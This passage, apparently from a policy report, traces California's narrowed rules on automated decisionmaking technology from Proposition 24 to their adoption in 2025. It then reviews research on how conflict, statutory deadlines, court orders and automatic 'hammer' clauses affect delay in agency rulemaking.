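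In 2019 legislators considered several bills to amend the new Act, and the Act's backers saw the bills as an attempt to weaken it. They returned to the ballot with Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020. The measure lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and guaranteed it annual funding. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, including the chair, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses appoint the others. Elected officials therefore choose the people who run the agency but cannot easily cancel its duties.

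Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules in 15 new areas by July 1, 2022. One area was people's right to learn about a company's use of "automated decisionmaking technology" and to opt out of it. The initiative did not define that term.

### A missed deadline and a lawsuit

The agency published its first proposal a week after the deadline for finishing the rules. In March 2023 it completed rules for 12 of the 15 areas, leaving out cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments, and automated decisions. Opposing objections can't explain why it missed the 2022 deadline, because it had not yet proposed anything. A likelier cause is that it had to hire its first staff while it wrote the rules.

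Missing the deadline had no automatic consequence. The agency said it would not enforce the law in the three unfinished areas until it had final rules. Companies could therefore keep using software to make decisions about people without letting them opt out.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) sued the day after the first rules became final. It asked the court to make the agency finish the remaining rules promptly and to block all enforcement of Proposition 24 until a year after the last of them. Proposition 24 had set a July 2022 deadline for the rules and a July 2023 start for enforcement, so CalChamber argued that voters wanted companies to have a year to prepare. CalChamber called enforcing a law against businesses that did not yet know the rules unfair, according to CalChamber Alert's *Sac Court* (2023).

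The trial court partly agreed on June 30, 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin. It ruled that the agency could not enforce any rule until a year after that rule became final, but it did not order the agency to write the missing rules. The agency and the attorney general asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the decision, arguing that the delay hurt consumers and the businesses that had already complied in good faith (CPPA (2023)).

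In February 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled for the agency. The judges found that the initiative set a fixed date for enforcement and did not clearly require a year's wait after each rule. The year between the two dates might have been meant to help companies prepare, or equally to give a new agency time to hire staff. The agency could also consider how new a rule was when deciding whether to investigate. By then the trial court's order had blocked enforcement for seven months and had seven weeks left.

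The ruling mattered more for the rules not yet written. If CalChamber had won everything it asked for, a delay in the last rule would have suspended all of Proposition 24, giving companies a strong reason to prolong the dispute over automated decisions. On the agency's timetable, enforcement in that case could not have begun before September 2026. The Court of Appeal also left the trial court free to order faster work on the missing rules, so the agency faced a legal risk if it left them unwritten.

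### The proposal and its opponents

Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act* dates an early draft on automated decisions to November 27, 2023. The California Privacy Protection Agency released a fuller package in July 2024 and began the formal rulemaking that November. California's one-year limit on rulemakings gave it until November 2025 to finish.

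Under the proposal, a company that used covered technology for an important decision about someone would have to tell the person beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. It would also have to explain, on request, how the technology reached its result. The proposal covered tools that replaced human judgment and those that "substantially facilitated" it, for example by producing a score that a manager treated as a key factor.

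The agency officially estimated that the whole package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year after that (CPPA, 2024). Cybersecurity audits made up $2.1 billion of the first-year cost and automated decisions $0.8 billion, according to a critique that CalChamber (2024) published. The critique called these figures too low because they left out how consumers and businesses would react to the rules.

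By the end of the comment period in February 2025, the agency had received 630 submissions. Staff told the board that about 430 came from a letter-writing campaign in favour of the draft, about 165 from industry and 13 from civil society organisations (CPPA, 2025). These numbers are a poor measure of support, since 56 labour, consumer and civil liberties groups signed a single comment.

Civil society groups wanted the draft's definition to cover any technology that assisted a decision, while industry wanted it to cover only decisions that software made alone. Staff reported "no clear consensus" and offered the board three alternatives to the draft, one broader and two narrower.

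The business group CalChamber (2025) also argued that the draft exceeded the agency's authority and intruded on the work of the legislature and the governor. On the last day for comments, 18 legislators from both parties made the same case in the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), denying that the agency had any authority over AI and citing the agency's estimate that the package would initially eliminate 98,000 jobs. CalChamber had drafted their letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025), and the lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, confirmed industry's part in it. That makes the letter weaker evidence of independent concern in the legislature, although 18 members agreed to sign it.

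Mactaggart, who had helped write Proposition 24 and now sat on the agency's board, was the most surprising critic. He warned his colleagues on April 4 that they would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties". He said critics were already claiming that the draft violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and that it would stop companies advertising to their own customers, which Proposition 24 was meant to allow. He also feared that strict rules would help people in Washington who wanted to override state privacy law. The House of Representatives soon passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state rules on AI and automated decisions. The agency lobbied against the ban, and the Senate removed it, as staff recounted in CPPA's *Meeting of the California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2025).

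Unions and privacy groups feared that the agency would retreat, and in an open letter on April 15 they urged the board to proceed "as directed by the state's voters" (EPIC 2025). About a week later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board that the rules could have "significant unintended consequences" and that the agency could do its duty without "venturing into areas beyond its mandate", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

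On April 4, before Newsom sent his letter, the board told staff to narrow the rules, so the letter did not cause the retreat. Newsom wrote that he was "pleased to learn" of the decision, as quoted in the National Law Review. But he also wrote that his office had been raising its concerns with the agency's staff for a year, so he may have influenced the board before he sent the letter.

### What the agency cut

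On May 1, 2025, the board voted 5–0 to publish a much narrower draft for comment. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the changes, and Kelley Drye's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI* lists the decisions the original draft covered. The figures in the table are the agency's.

| | Proposal of November 2024 | Final rules |
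|---|---|---|
| Technology | Replaces human judgment or substantially facilitates it | Replaces human judgment or substantially replaces it |
| Subjects of decisions | Finance, housing, education, jobs, healthcare, insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods such as groceries and medicines | Finance, housing, education, jobs and healthcare |
| Profiling | Of workers, students and people in public places, and for behavioural advertising | No longer triggers the right to opt out |
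| Training systems on personal data | Covered for some uses | No longer triggers the right to opt out |
| First-year cost, automated decision rules | $834 million | $143 million |
| First-year cost, whole package | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Ten-year cost, whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

The most important change is to which technology the rules cover. Suppose a letting agent refuses someone a flat mainly because screening software gave them a low score. The original proposal would have given the applicant rights to notice, an explanation and an opt-out. The final rules don't give the applicant these rights if the agent knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

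A letting agent who approves whatever the software recommends does not meet that test, so the rules are harder to avoid than New York City's hiring law. But each California company judges for itself whether its reviewers do enough, and members of the public complained that employers could in effect exempt themselves from the rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). Colorado's replacement law reaches further because it covers software that "materially influences" a human's decision.

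The agency estimated that 5,233 firms would have to follow the final rules on automated decisions. It based this on its own "knowledge and expertise", so the number is an informed guess. The fall in the estimated cost of the whole package also overstates what companies won, because part of it came from a new assumption about how much security work companies already do, and part from spreading the first cybersecurity audits over three years. The fall in the estimated cost of the automated decision rules reflects the concessions more directly, because far fewer companies have to comply.

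The agency estimated that the package would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from companies avoiding losses through better cybersecurity. It gave no figure for the benefits of the automated decision rules, such as a fairer chance of a loan or a job. Officials therefore had a dollar cost for those rules but no dollar benefit to compare it with, which made the rules an easy target for cuts.

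The agency said it wanted to match other jurisdictions and "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and that it might revisit the definitions later. According to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT*, the agency also deleted every reference to artificial intelligence to leave the legislature room to write a broader AI law. The rules can still apply to AI that processes personal data.

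Several business groups supported the new draft, and a lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce called it a "step in the right direction" (Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025)). Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, described the rules on automated decisions as "cut to the bone". The board made no further substantive changes after another round of comments. It adopted the rules unanimously on July 24, and both industry groups and consumer advocates criticised them that day (Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025)). California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state agencies' rules, approved them on September 22 (CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*).

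### Did the agency's design break the deadlock?

Colorado's legislators could rewrite their law, but California's legislators and governor could not simply cancel the agency's duty to write the rules, because Proposition 24 allows only amendments that further its purpose. The agency also had its own money, about $12.3 million from the state's general fund for 2025–26.

The one-year limit also helped. If the agency had missed it, it would have had to publish a new notice, economic assessment and statement of reasons, and take comments for another 45 days. Staff planned the spring of 2025 around the November deadline. They asked the board for instructions in April so that they could bring it a new text in May and still have time for extra comments. Proposition 24's own deadline carried no such penalty, and by then the agency was almost three years past it.

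None of this explains why the rules became so narrow. Almost every important change went in the direction business had asked for. According to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, two leaders whom advocates saw as allies had left in the months before: Vinhcent Le, the board member who led the drafting, and Ashkan Soltani, the executive director. EPIC's Kara Williams told the outlet that the rules had become "weaker and weaker" with each version. In *EPIC's Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better*, her organisation blamed lobbying by technology companies and pressure from Newsom.

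Time pressure is a poor excuse for ignoring the advocates' last objections, because the board adopted the rules four months before the deadline and had enough time to revise the text and hold another short round of comments.

Doubts about the agency's authority are a reasonable explanation for dropping behavioural advertising, since Mactaggart said the initiative was meant to let companies advertise to their own customers. They are a weaker explanation for dropping tools that assist a human. Mactaggart told the board that he and his co-authors had taken their wording from the EU's data protection law but deliberately left out the word "solely" to avoid a "huge loophole". He now regretted that choice, but voters had approved the broader wording. Consumer Watchdog argued that Proposition 24 had given the agency broad authority, and the board chose not to use all of it.

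Businesses did not get everything they wanted either. On the day of the vote, CalChamber (2025) said the rules were "primed to cause significant harm" to the economy and that Newsom's requests seemed to have "fallen on deaf ears". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the 83 percent cut in the estimated first-year cost of the automated decision rules. But companies that let software decide alone must now offer rights they did not have to offer before. They must also pay for cybersecurity audits, which make up 71 percent of the package's remaining cost.

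An agency controlled by industry could have let the November deadline pass, since companies were free to carry on without a rule. The agency's design therefore better explains why California has a rule at all, while pressure from business and its allies better explains how little the rule covers. The narrow scope may also have helped the rule survive, since it made the lawsuits Mactaggart predicted less likely and won the votes of all five board members, including his. Nobody knows whether a stricter rule would have survived, because the board never adopted one.

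### Since the rules took effect

The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to use the time to find out where they rely on such decisions. As of early December 2026, no company has had to offer an opt-out under these rules, so it is too early to tell how many people will opt out, or how many companies will say that a human reviewer puts them outside the rules.

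The other duties start even later. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess the privacy risks of activities they began before the rules took effect, and until April 2028 to send the agency a summary of their first assessments. The first cybersecurity audit reports, from companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, are also due that month.

The rulemaking has thus given companies the year of preparation that the Court of Appeal said the initiative did not guarantee them. If the agency had met its original deadline, it could have enforced the right to opt out of automated decisions from July 2023. The delay gave companies another three and a half years in which they did not have to offer that right to the people they made automated decisions about.

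## What studies of many rules say about conflict and delay

People write about the truck speed limiter rule, drone privacy and AV STEP because they stalled, and hardly anyone writes about rules that drew the same objections but went through on time. Researchers call this a *selection problem*, so cases like these can show how objections from both sides might stop a rule, but not how often they do.

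Studying only failed rules can mislead. Suppose agencies propose 1,000 rules, and 400 of them draw opposing objections. The agencies fail to finish 100 of those 400 and 150 of the other 600. The failure rate is 25 percent in both groups, so the objections made no difference. But a researcher who looked only at the 250 failures would find 100 rules with angry comments from both sides, and could convincingly blame conflict for each of those failures.

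The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) makes a similar point about White House review. Uncertainty about policy or a disagreement inside the agency may delay a rule even when review appears to be the cause. A single case can't show which caused the delay, so researchers need to study many rules, both quick and slow.

### Do procedures slow rules down?

Most of the large studies test a related claim, the *ossification thesis*, which the law professor Thomas McGarity set out in a 1992 article. According to this thesis, courts, the White House and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies take too long to write rules, abandon them or avoid writing them. The thesis is relevant to opposing objections because each side gets much of its power to cause trouble from these requirements, especially the duty to answer criticism under threat of a lawsuit.

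In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason and Susan Yackee identified 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed from 1950 to 1990 and searched for the final version of each. The department regulates grazing, mining, national parks and endangered species, among other things.

| Interior Department rules | 1950–75 | 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
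| Finished rules that took about 200 days or less | 80% | 40% |
| Finished rules that took a year or less | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Rules took longer after 1975, but the department abandoned almost the same share of them as before and issued over 50 percent more rules per year. Only 17 rules in the whole period, under 1 percent, took five years or more. Some of the extra time probably went into better explanations. In a typical early notice, from 1959, officials wrote only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented".

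Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that the Yackees had compared the wrong periods and used the wrong benchmark, which was to call rulemaking ossified if most rules took longer than two years. Pierce preferred to rely on people who know the agencies' work, many of whom consider the delays a serious problem, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. The dispute is mainly about how much delay is too much. The share of proposals that agencies abandoned matters more for the theory of opposed objections, and that share barely changed.

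Studies of other agencies also give the thesis little support. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might have sped rules up. The effect weakened or reversed as proposals got older, so the requirements may still have delayed a small group of old proposals. According to The Regulatory Review, Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found in 1992 that White House review had barely any link to how long 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules took.

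Lawsuits also seem to defeat fewer rules than officials might fear. Yackee and Yackee describe a study by William Jordan of 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the D.C. Circuit sent a rule back to the agency. The agency ultimately failed to do what it had set out to do in only five of them. An official who drops a rule to avoid a lawsuit may therefore be overestimating the risk of losing the rule for good, though not the work of defending it.

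### What the comments reveal

None of these studies measured opposition. *Does the amount of participation matter* (2008), by Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University, comes closer. Shapiro, who is not the scholar of the same surname who wrote about inaction and the courts, compared the number of comments, the agencies' responses and the time they took to finish. He used Boolean analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns, cites the paper as evidence from a small sample that mass participation may prolong rulemaking.

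Such evidence can't easily separate the effect of conflict from that of a rule's importance. An expensive rule attracts more comments and needs more analysis, so it might be slow even if every commenter approved. The number of comments is also a poor measure of conflict. Most comments on federal rules come from organised campaigns, according to Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure*, and ten thousand copies of one letter show strong feeling on only one side. One such campaign supplied most of the comments on California's rules on automated decisions.

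In *When Will They Listen*, a later study for the Mercatus Center, Stuart Shapiro sorted comments on highly salient rules by what they asked for. Agencies agreed with 35 percent of requests for a stricter rule and 41 percent of requests for a looser one. They wrote their longest replies to legal objections but accepted only 14 percent of them. Agencies paralysed by demands from both sides would presumably have rejected nearly all of those demands. But agencies usually publish their replies with the final rule, so a study of replies will mostly cover rules that were issued. The averages also don't show how often one rule drew both kinds of request.

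Disagreement may instead leave the agency's draft unchanged. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules under White House review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. They argue that groups have most influence when they agree with each other. Maraam Dwidar similarly found that agencies respond most to coalitions of different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). If opposing groups offset each other's influence, the agency can issue the rule it originally wanted rather than do nothing.

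More recent research has not filled this gap. Judge-Lord describes the idea that mass participation changes the politics of rulemaking as "largely untested". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* analysed all 52,715 comments on five climate and energy rules from the Biden years, but it focused on who gets to take part.

### Endangered species and two-sided pressure

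In *Delay on the Path to the Endangered Species List* (1997), the economist Amy Ando studied proposals to protect species between 1990 and 1994, counting supporters and opponents separately. Protection can stop landowners from developing a species' habitat, so people who live nearby often oppose it, while conservationists support it. Owners can clear the land until the Fish and Wildlife Service decides.

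Ando estimated how comments changed the chance that the Service would decide at any given moment, if it had not already decided. The analysis covered 211 packages of species that the Service had proposed together. Ando calculated the waiting times below for the 104 packages with comment data.

| Comments on a proposal | Expected wait, compared with no comments |
|---|---|
| 1 opposing | 14 weeks longer |
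| 200 opposing and 200 supporting | 7 weeks longer |
| 1,000 opposing and 1,000 supporting | 15 weeks shorter |
| 1,000 supporting | 25 weeks shorter |

A single opposing comment with no support delayed a decision more than 200 comments on each side did. Support offset opposition, whereas a stalemate should make decisions slowest when both sides apply pressure. The Service also withdrew only 1 percent of its proposals, though it had not yet decided on more than a quarter of them when Ando's data ended.

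This is still a weak test of opposing objections. Supporters of a listing generally wanted the Service to adopt its proposal and did not object that it was too weak. Many supporting comments were routine approvals from other government agencies. The law also required the Service to ignore economic costs, which gave it less freedom to back down than most agencies have.

The statistical model estimates an effect for each side and combines the two, with no separate term for proposals that faced both, so it could not have isolated any extra delay caused by conflict itself. Some of the estimates behind Ando's waiting times were not statistically significant. The figures for 1,000 comments must rest on few packages, since half of all packages drew no opposing comments and one drew nearly 19,000.

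In a later article, *Do Interest Groups Compete*, Ando (2003) tested whether each side adjusts its pressure in response to the other's. The evidence did not support this, although groups did respond to their own costs and benefits. Two-sided fights should therefore be most common where both sides have a lot at stake, and those rules might be slow even without a fight.

### Rules that never reach the public

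Yackee and Yackee timed Interior Department rules from the publication of the proposal. This can completely miss rules that an agency never proposes because it expects objections from both sides. Suppose an agency considers 100 rules, shelves 30 for that reason, publishes 70 and finishes 63. It finishes 90 percent of the rules it proposes, even though fear of conflict stopped nearly a third of those it considered. Yackee and Yackee accept that agencies may hold back controversial proposals, but say they can't test for it. They also left withdrawn proposals out of their calculation of how long rules take.

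A study that starts at the proposal would also leave out the years that the truck petitions and EPIC's drone petition waited for an answer. NHTSA's missing driving standard would not appear either. The agency relied on voluntary guidance instead, which may be unusual. Yackee and Yackee cite Connor Raso's finding that five agencies issued an average of only about eight significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules.

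Ando's endangered species research offers a rare view of the stage before a proposal, because the Service published a list of species it planned to propose. Species that left the list had waited an average of 849 days, compared with 461 days between proposal and decision. More than half of the 371 species were still on the list when the data ended.

Politics also had a larger effect before a species was formally proposed. Species in areas represented by a pro-environment member of a subcommittee overseeing the law reached the proposal stage about two and a half years sooner. Where a member favoured land use, they took about a year longer. The legislators made no reliable difference after a proposal was issued. Ando could not tell whether the pressure came from the legislators or their constituents.

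The *Unified Agenda*, a list of planned rules that federal agencies publish twice a year, could reveal more abandoned ideas. O'Connell (2007) used it to build a dataset covering 1983 to 2003. But the agenda omits rules that agencies never planned, and it does not record who objected.

### Waiting for better politics

The political scientist Rachel Potter explains delay differently, arguing that officials use timing to protect their rules. Because a president, Congress or a court can overturn a rule or punish the agency that wrote it, officials hurry when these overseers are friendly and slow down when they are hostile, hoping that things will improve. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), Potter tested this on more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules moved significantly more slowly when overseers were more likely to disagree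 with the agency, and the complexity of the rules did not explain the difference.

Potter's account fits some of the dates in the drone and vehicle cases. The FAA published the final Remote ID rule five days before a change of president, and NHTSA published its AV STEP proposal five days before the next one. Both drew conflicting comments, but only Remote ID was final before the new president took office.

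Opposition in Congress does not always stop an agency from issuing rules. *Writing the Rules of the Game* (Potter 2014) recounts that after Republicans won the House in 2010, the head of the EPA testified there twelve times in a year, yet the agency issued more than 150 significant rules during that Congress. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, quoted in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2016), had observed that the EPA faced as many complaints and lawsuits from environmentalists as from industry.

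Potter later found that agencies under pressure from interest groups write complicated rules and set short rulemaking periods, according to the Niskanen Center. These tactics help get a rule past its opponents, and an agency that only wanted to avoid trouble would not need them.

The 2017 study measured the overseers' politics but not which side the comments took, so it can't rule out an effect from opposing objections. The two explanations may overlap, since a company can complain to a friendly committee chairman while an advocacy group complains to the White House. An agency that then waits for an election is responding to the company and the advocacy group as well as to its overseers.

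Management and funding also matter. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, found that agencies finished economically significant rules faster when more kinds of staff worked closely on them. Endangered species waited a median of 9.1 years for protection in 2000–2009, although the legal limit is about two. Researchers quoted by the Missoula Current attributed much of the delay to inadequate funding under both parties. Statutory deadlines, which Bertelli and Doherty (2019) study in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, may also affect how long rules take.

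### How large the effect would have to be

When a rule attacked from both sides fails, conflict is the more likely explanation only if it more than doubles the risk of failure. Potter calculates that nearly three quarters of more than 4,000 proposals from 2000 to 2010 became binding rules, so roughly a quarter did not. If a quarter of rules attacked from only one side fail, then more than half of those attacked from both sides would have to fail. If only 35 percent did, conflict would account for 10 of every 35 failures, and some other cause would be more likely in any single case.

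By the same reasoning, conflict would have to double the normal wait to explain half of the total. Ando estimates a far smaller increase of 14 percent, or seven weeks, with 200 comments on each side. The truck agencies took almost nine years from proposal to withdrawal.

None of these researchers measured how often agencies abandon proposals that one side calls too strict and the other too weak. If opposition from both sides raised the abandonment rate from 25 to 50 percent, a study of about 60 such proposals and 60 similar ones attacked from only one side would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. The hard part would be reading the comments to determine whether each commenter wanted a stricter or weaker rule, and matching proposals of similar cost and political support.

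If that study found no difference, it would be good evidence that conflict rarely leads officials to abandon a published draft. It would not show whether fear of conflict stops them from publishing drafts in the first place.

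## Deadlines, automatic outcomes and court orders

Agencies find it easy to do nothing when inaction has few consequences for them. Legislators can add consequences by setting a deadline, or by adding a *hammer*, a clause that makes a specified outcome take effect automatically if the agency misses the deadline. Judges can also order a late agency to act.

### Deadlines that agencies miss

Congress sets a deadline for only about 8 percent of federal rules, and agencies usually miss it. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that agencies met 27 percent of their deadlines between 1988 and 2003. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, put the figure at 47 percent of 2,684 deadlines from 1995 to 2014. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that agencies improved, because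 Atherley counted a deadline for a final rule as met if the agency issued a temporary rule on time.

Deadlines speed agencies up a little. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with a deadline took about 100 fewer days than similar rules without one, while the average rule took 511 days. Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which are probably slower to write, so the true effect may be larger. Even a much larger effect would be small compared with the delays of five to ten years in the truck and drone cases.

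Deadlines can also lead to worse decisions. Agencies with a deadline more often issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Both camps then object to a rule already in force. Their conflict can no longer stop the agency from issuing the rule, but the agency has written it without comments that might have improved the text. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews research showing that the EPA analysed costs and benefits better when it had more time. It also describes a study in which the FDA was more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected when it was working to a deadline.

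Many deadlines are also unrealistic. According to Atherley, an agency needs 500 to 600 days to finish a rule it has already proposed, yet Congress often demands the whole job within two years. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) describes an extreme case. Congress allowed three years for a decision on a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the Department of Energy had about $25 million left for an application that was costing $14 million a month, less than two months' funding.

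Whether agencies meet their deadlines seems to depend more on the difficulty of the rules than on their number. In 2000 agencies faced 188 deadlines and met over 70 percent. In 2011 they faced 180, mostly under new laws on healthcare and banking, and met fewer than 35 percent. Conflict may have contributed, since both laws were bitterly contested, but the rules were also long and technical.

Agencies seldom face a penalty for missing a deadline. Washington Monthly called deadlines "essentially nonbinding", because an agency that can show it is working on a rule has little to fear except embarrassment. Nothing takes effect automatically when the deadline passes. Congress can hold hearings or threaten the agency's budget, but in practice it can't sue. Someone harmed by the delay may be able to sue, but will at best win a new deadline. The FAA missed its drone deadlines and California's privacy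 agency missed its deadline by three years, and both times the existing law stayed in force.

Agencies take deadlines set by judges more seriously than those set by Congress. Atherley found that they met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 court deadlines, against 47 percent of congressional ones. That comparison exaggerates the effect of a court order, because more than 500 of the court deadlines fell on the EPA and the Department of the Interior, which also met over 60 percent of their congressional deadlines. Agencies can also often negotiate a court's timetable, so the dates are more realistic. But the EPA met almost 90 percent of its court deadlines and only 64.5 percent of its congressional ones, so a judge's order probably has some effect.

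### The ban on burying hazardous waste

The best-known automatic outcomes, called hammers, are in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Congress had told the EPA in 1976 to regulate hazardous waste, and by the early 1980s members were frustrated with its slow progress. Until the EPA acted, companies could go on burying untreated waste, so delay saved them money.

The amendments reversed this. They banned the disposal of hazardous waste on land, starting on a series of fixed dates, unless the EPA found a disposal method safe or the waste met treatment standards that the agency was to write. A factory that sent used solvents to a landfill therefore needed the EPA to finish its standards, or it would have nowhere on land to send the waste. The dates below come from the text of the amendments.

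| Waste | Deadline | If the EPA did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Ban |
| Liquids containing cyanide, certain metals or PCBs, and some other wastes | July 8, 1987 | Ban |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | August 8, 1988 | Landfill allowed on conditions |
| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Landfill allowed on conditions |
| All the rest | May 8, 1990 | Ban |

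The two middle deadlines had what people in the industry called "soft hammers", which were a nuisance but much milder than a ban. A company could still use a landfill if the site met the technical requirements for new facilities and the company certified that it had no practical alternative.

The amendments contained 76 deadlines, eight of them with hammers, according to *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Of the deadlines that had come due by April 1988, the EPA had met three of the four with hammers and 24 of the 62 others. With only four hammer deadlines to judge by, the difference could be due to chance. If hammers had no effect and the EPA had the same 39 percent chance of meeting each deadline, it would still have met at least three of the four about one time in six.

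In August 1988 the EPA issued a rule for the first third of the remaining wastes, but it set standards for only some of them (EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes*). Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* (1990) reports that a manager at Chemical Waste Management, a large waste-treatment company, said the agency had missed both soft-hammer dates. By March 1990, two months before the full ban, the EPA had set standards for 121 wastes and had more than 415 to go. It issued the last rule on May 8, 1990, the day of the deadline.

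The agency postponed work when the consequence of missing a deadline was mild and finished it when the consequence was severe. The hammer may not be the only reason it finished, since by 1990 the agency also had more experience and no later date to which it could postpone the work. But agencies miss most ordinary final deadlines.

The rush caused problems. The EPA (1990) said it had based the new standards on available information and could revise them. There was not enough equipment to treat some wastes, so the agency gave companies up to two more years, until May 1992. The EPA had issued the rule despite opposing objections, but industry and environmental groups both sued, and in 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected parts of it, including provisions that let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them.

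The statutory deadlines also held back other work. About 2,500 treatment and disposal sites might have needed cleaning up, but GAO found that the EPA had put the deadlines first and had set no goals for the cleanup. At that pace the cleanup could have lasted until 2025, and contamination could have spread in the meantime. GAO concluded that the EPA and Congress would do better to agree on measurable goals. This would have given the agency more flexibility, but Congress had written the hammers because it no longer trusted the EPA to set its own pace.

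### Nutrition labels and the draft that became final

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on November 8, 1990, gave the FDA two years to finish rules on what food labels must show. If the agency missed the deadline, its proposed rules would automatically become final.

The FDA published its proposals in November 1991 and its final rules on January 6, 1993, about two months late. Under the law, the proposals had already become final by then, but the FDA replaced them before any company had to change a label. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes the FDA as having substantially met the deadline, which was unusual for the agency. The work was also quick for a set of rules that covered most packaged food in the country.

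Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that the hammer pushed officials to settle the main issues and strengthened their position against both food companies and other parts of the government. If the final rules were late, the FDA's draft would take effect, so a company that wanted a change had to persuade the agency before the deadline, and White House reviewers could not block the rules by delaying them. The Agriculture Department, which regulates meat labels, fought the FDA over the format until President Bush resolved the dispute in December 1992, largely in the FDA's favour.

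The FDA already wanted to overhaul food labels, so it might have acted fairly quickly without the hammer. The hammer mainly weakened those who could have stopped the overhaul. It would be much less useful with a reluctant agency, which could publish a weak draft and wait for it to become final.

Magill also found problems similar to those at the EPA. The FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to more junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. The evidence on the quality of the rules is weaker than the evidence on speed, because nobody can compare them with the rules the FDA would have written with more time.

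### How the choice changes

The table uses invented numbers to show why these devices work differently when an agency is attacked from both sides. A strict rule brings the agency 6 points of trouble from industry and 1 from advocates, and a weak rule brings the reverse, so the total is 7 either way. Only the outcome of issuing no rule varies in the table.

| If the agency issues no rule | Trouble from industry | Trouble from advocates | Total |
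|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It misses a deadline that nobody enforces | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| It misses a deadline that a court enforces | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| The activity is banned | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Its strict draft becomes final | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Something happens that both camps dislike | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Missing an ordinary deadline adds a point to the agency's penalty for waiting, because of the bad press and angry letters, but the agency still does nothing. If a court enforces the deadline, waiting becomes worse for the agency than issuing either rule, so it acts. A strict rule and a weak one are still equally bad for it, though, so the deadline gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

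The ban also changes what each camp wants. Industry now prefers even the strict rule (6) to no rule (9), so it stops stalling and may help the agency finish, as waste producers had reason to do in the 1980s. Advocates, however, prefer the ban (0) to the strict rule (1). A hammer that gives one camp everything it wants therefore gives that camp a reason to slow the agency down. If the law instead allowed the activity without limits after the deadline, industry would gain from delay.

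The same problem arises when a missed deadline makes the agency's draft final. If the draft is strict, advocates get their preferred rule by waiting, and industry must fight for every change. The agency no longer avoids any trouble by missing the deadline, because the result, and so the total opposition, is the same as if it had issued the strict rule. Whoever writes the draft therefore in effect sets the penalty for missing the deadline.

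The default in the last row is the most useful for ending a stalemate. Each camp would rather lose 3.5 in a compromise than 5 under the default, so both have reason to bargain. This is the kind of penalty default that Kaminski found missing from the federal privacy talks. It is hard to design because legislators must find an outcome that both sides dislike, that does not harm the public too much, and that people believe will happen.

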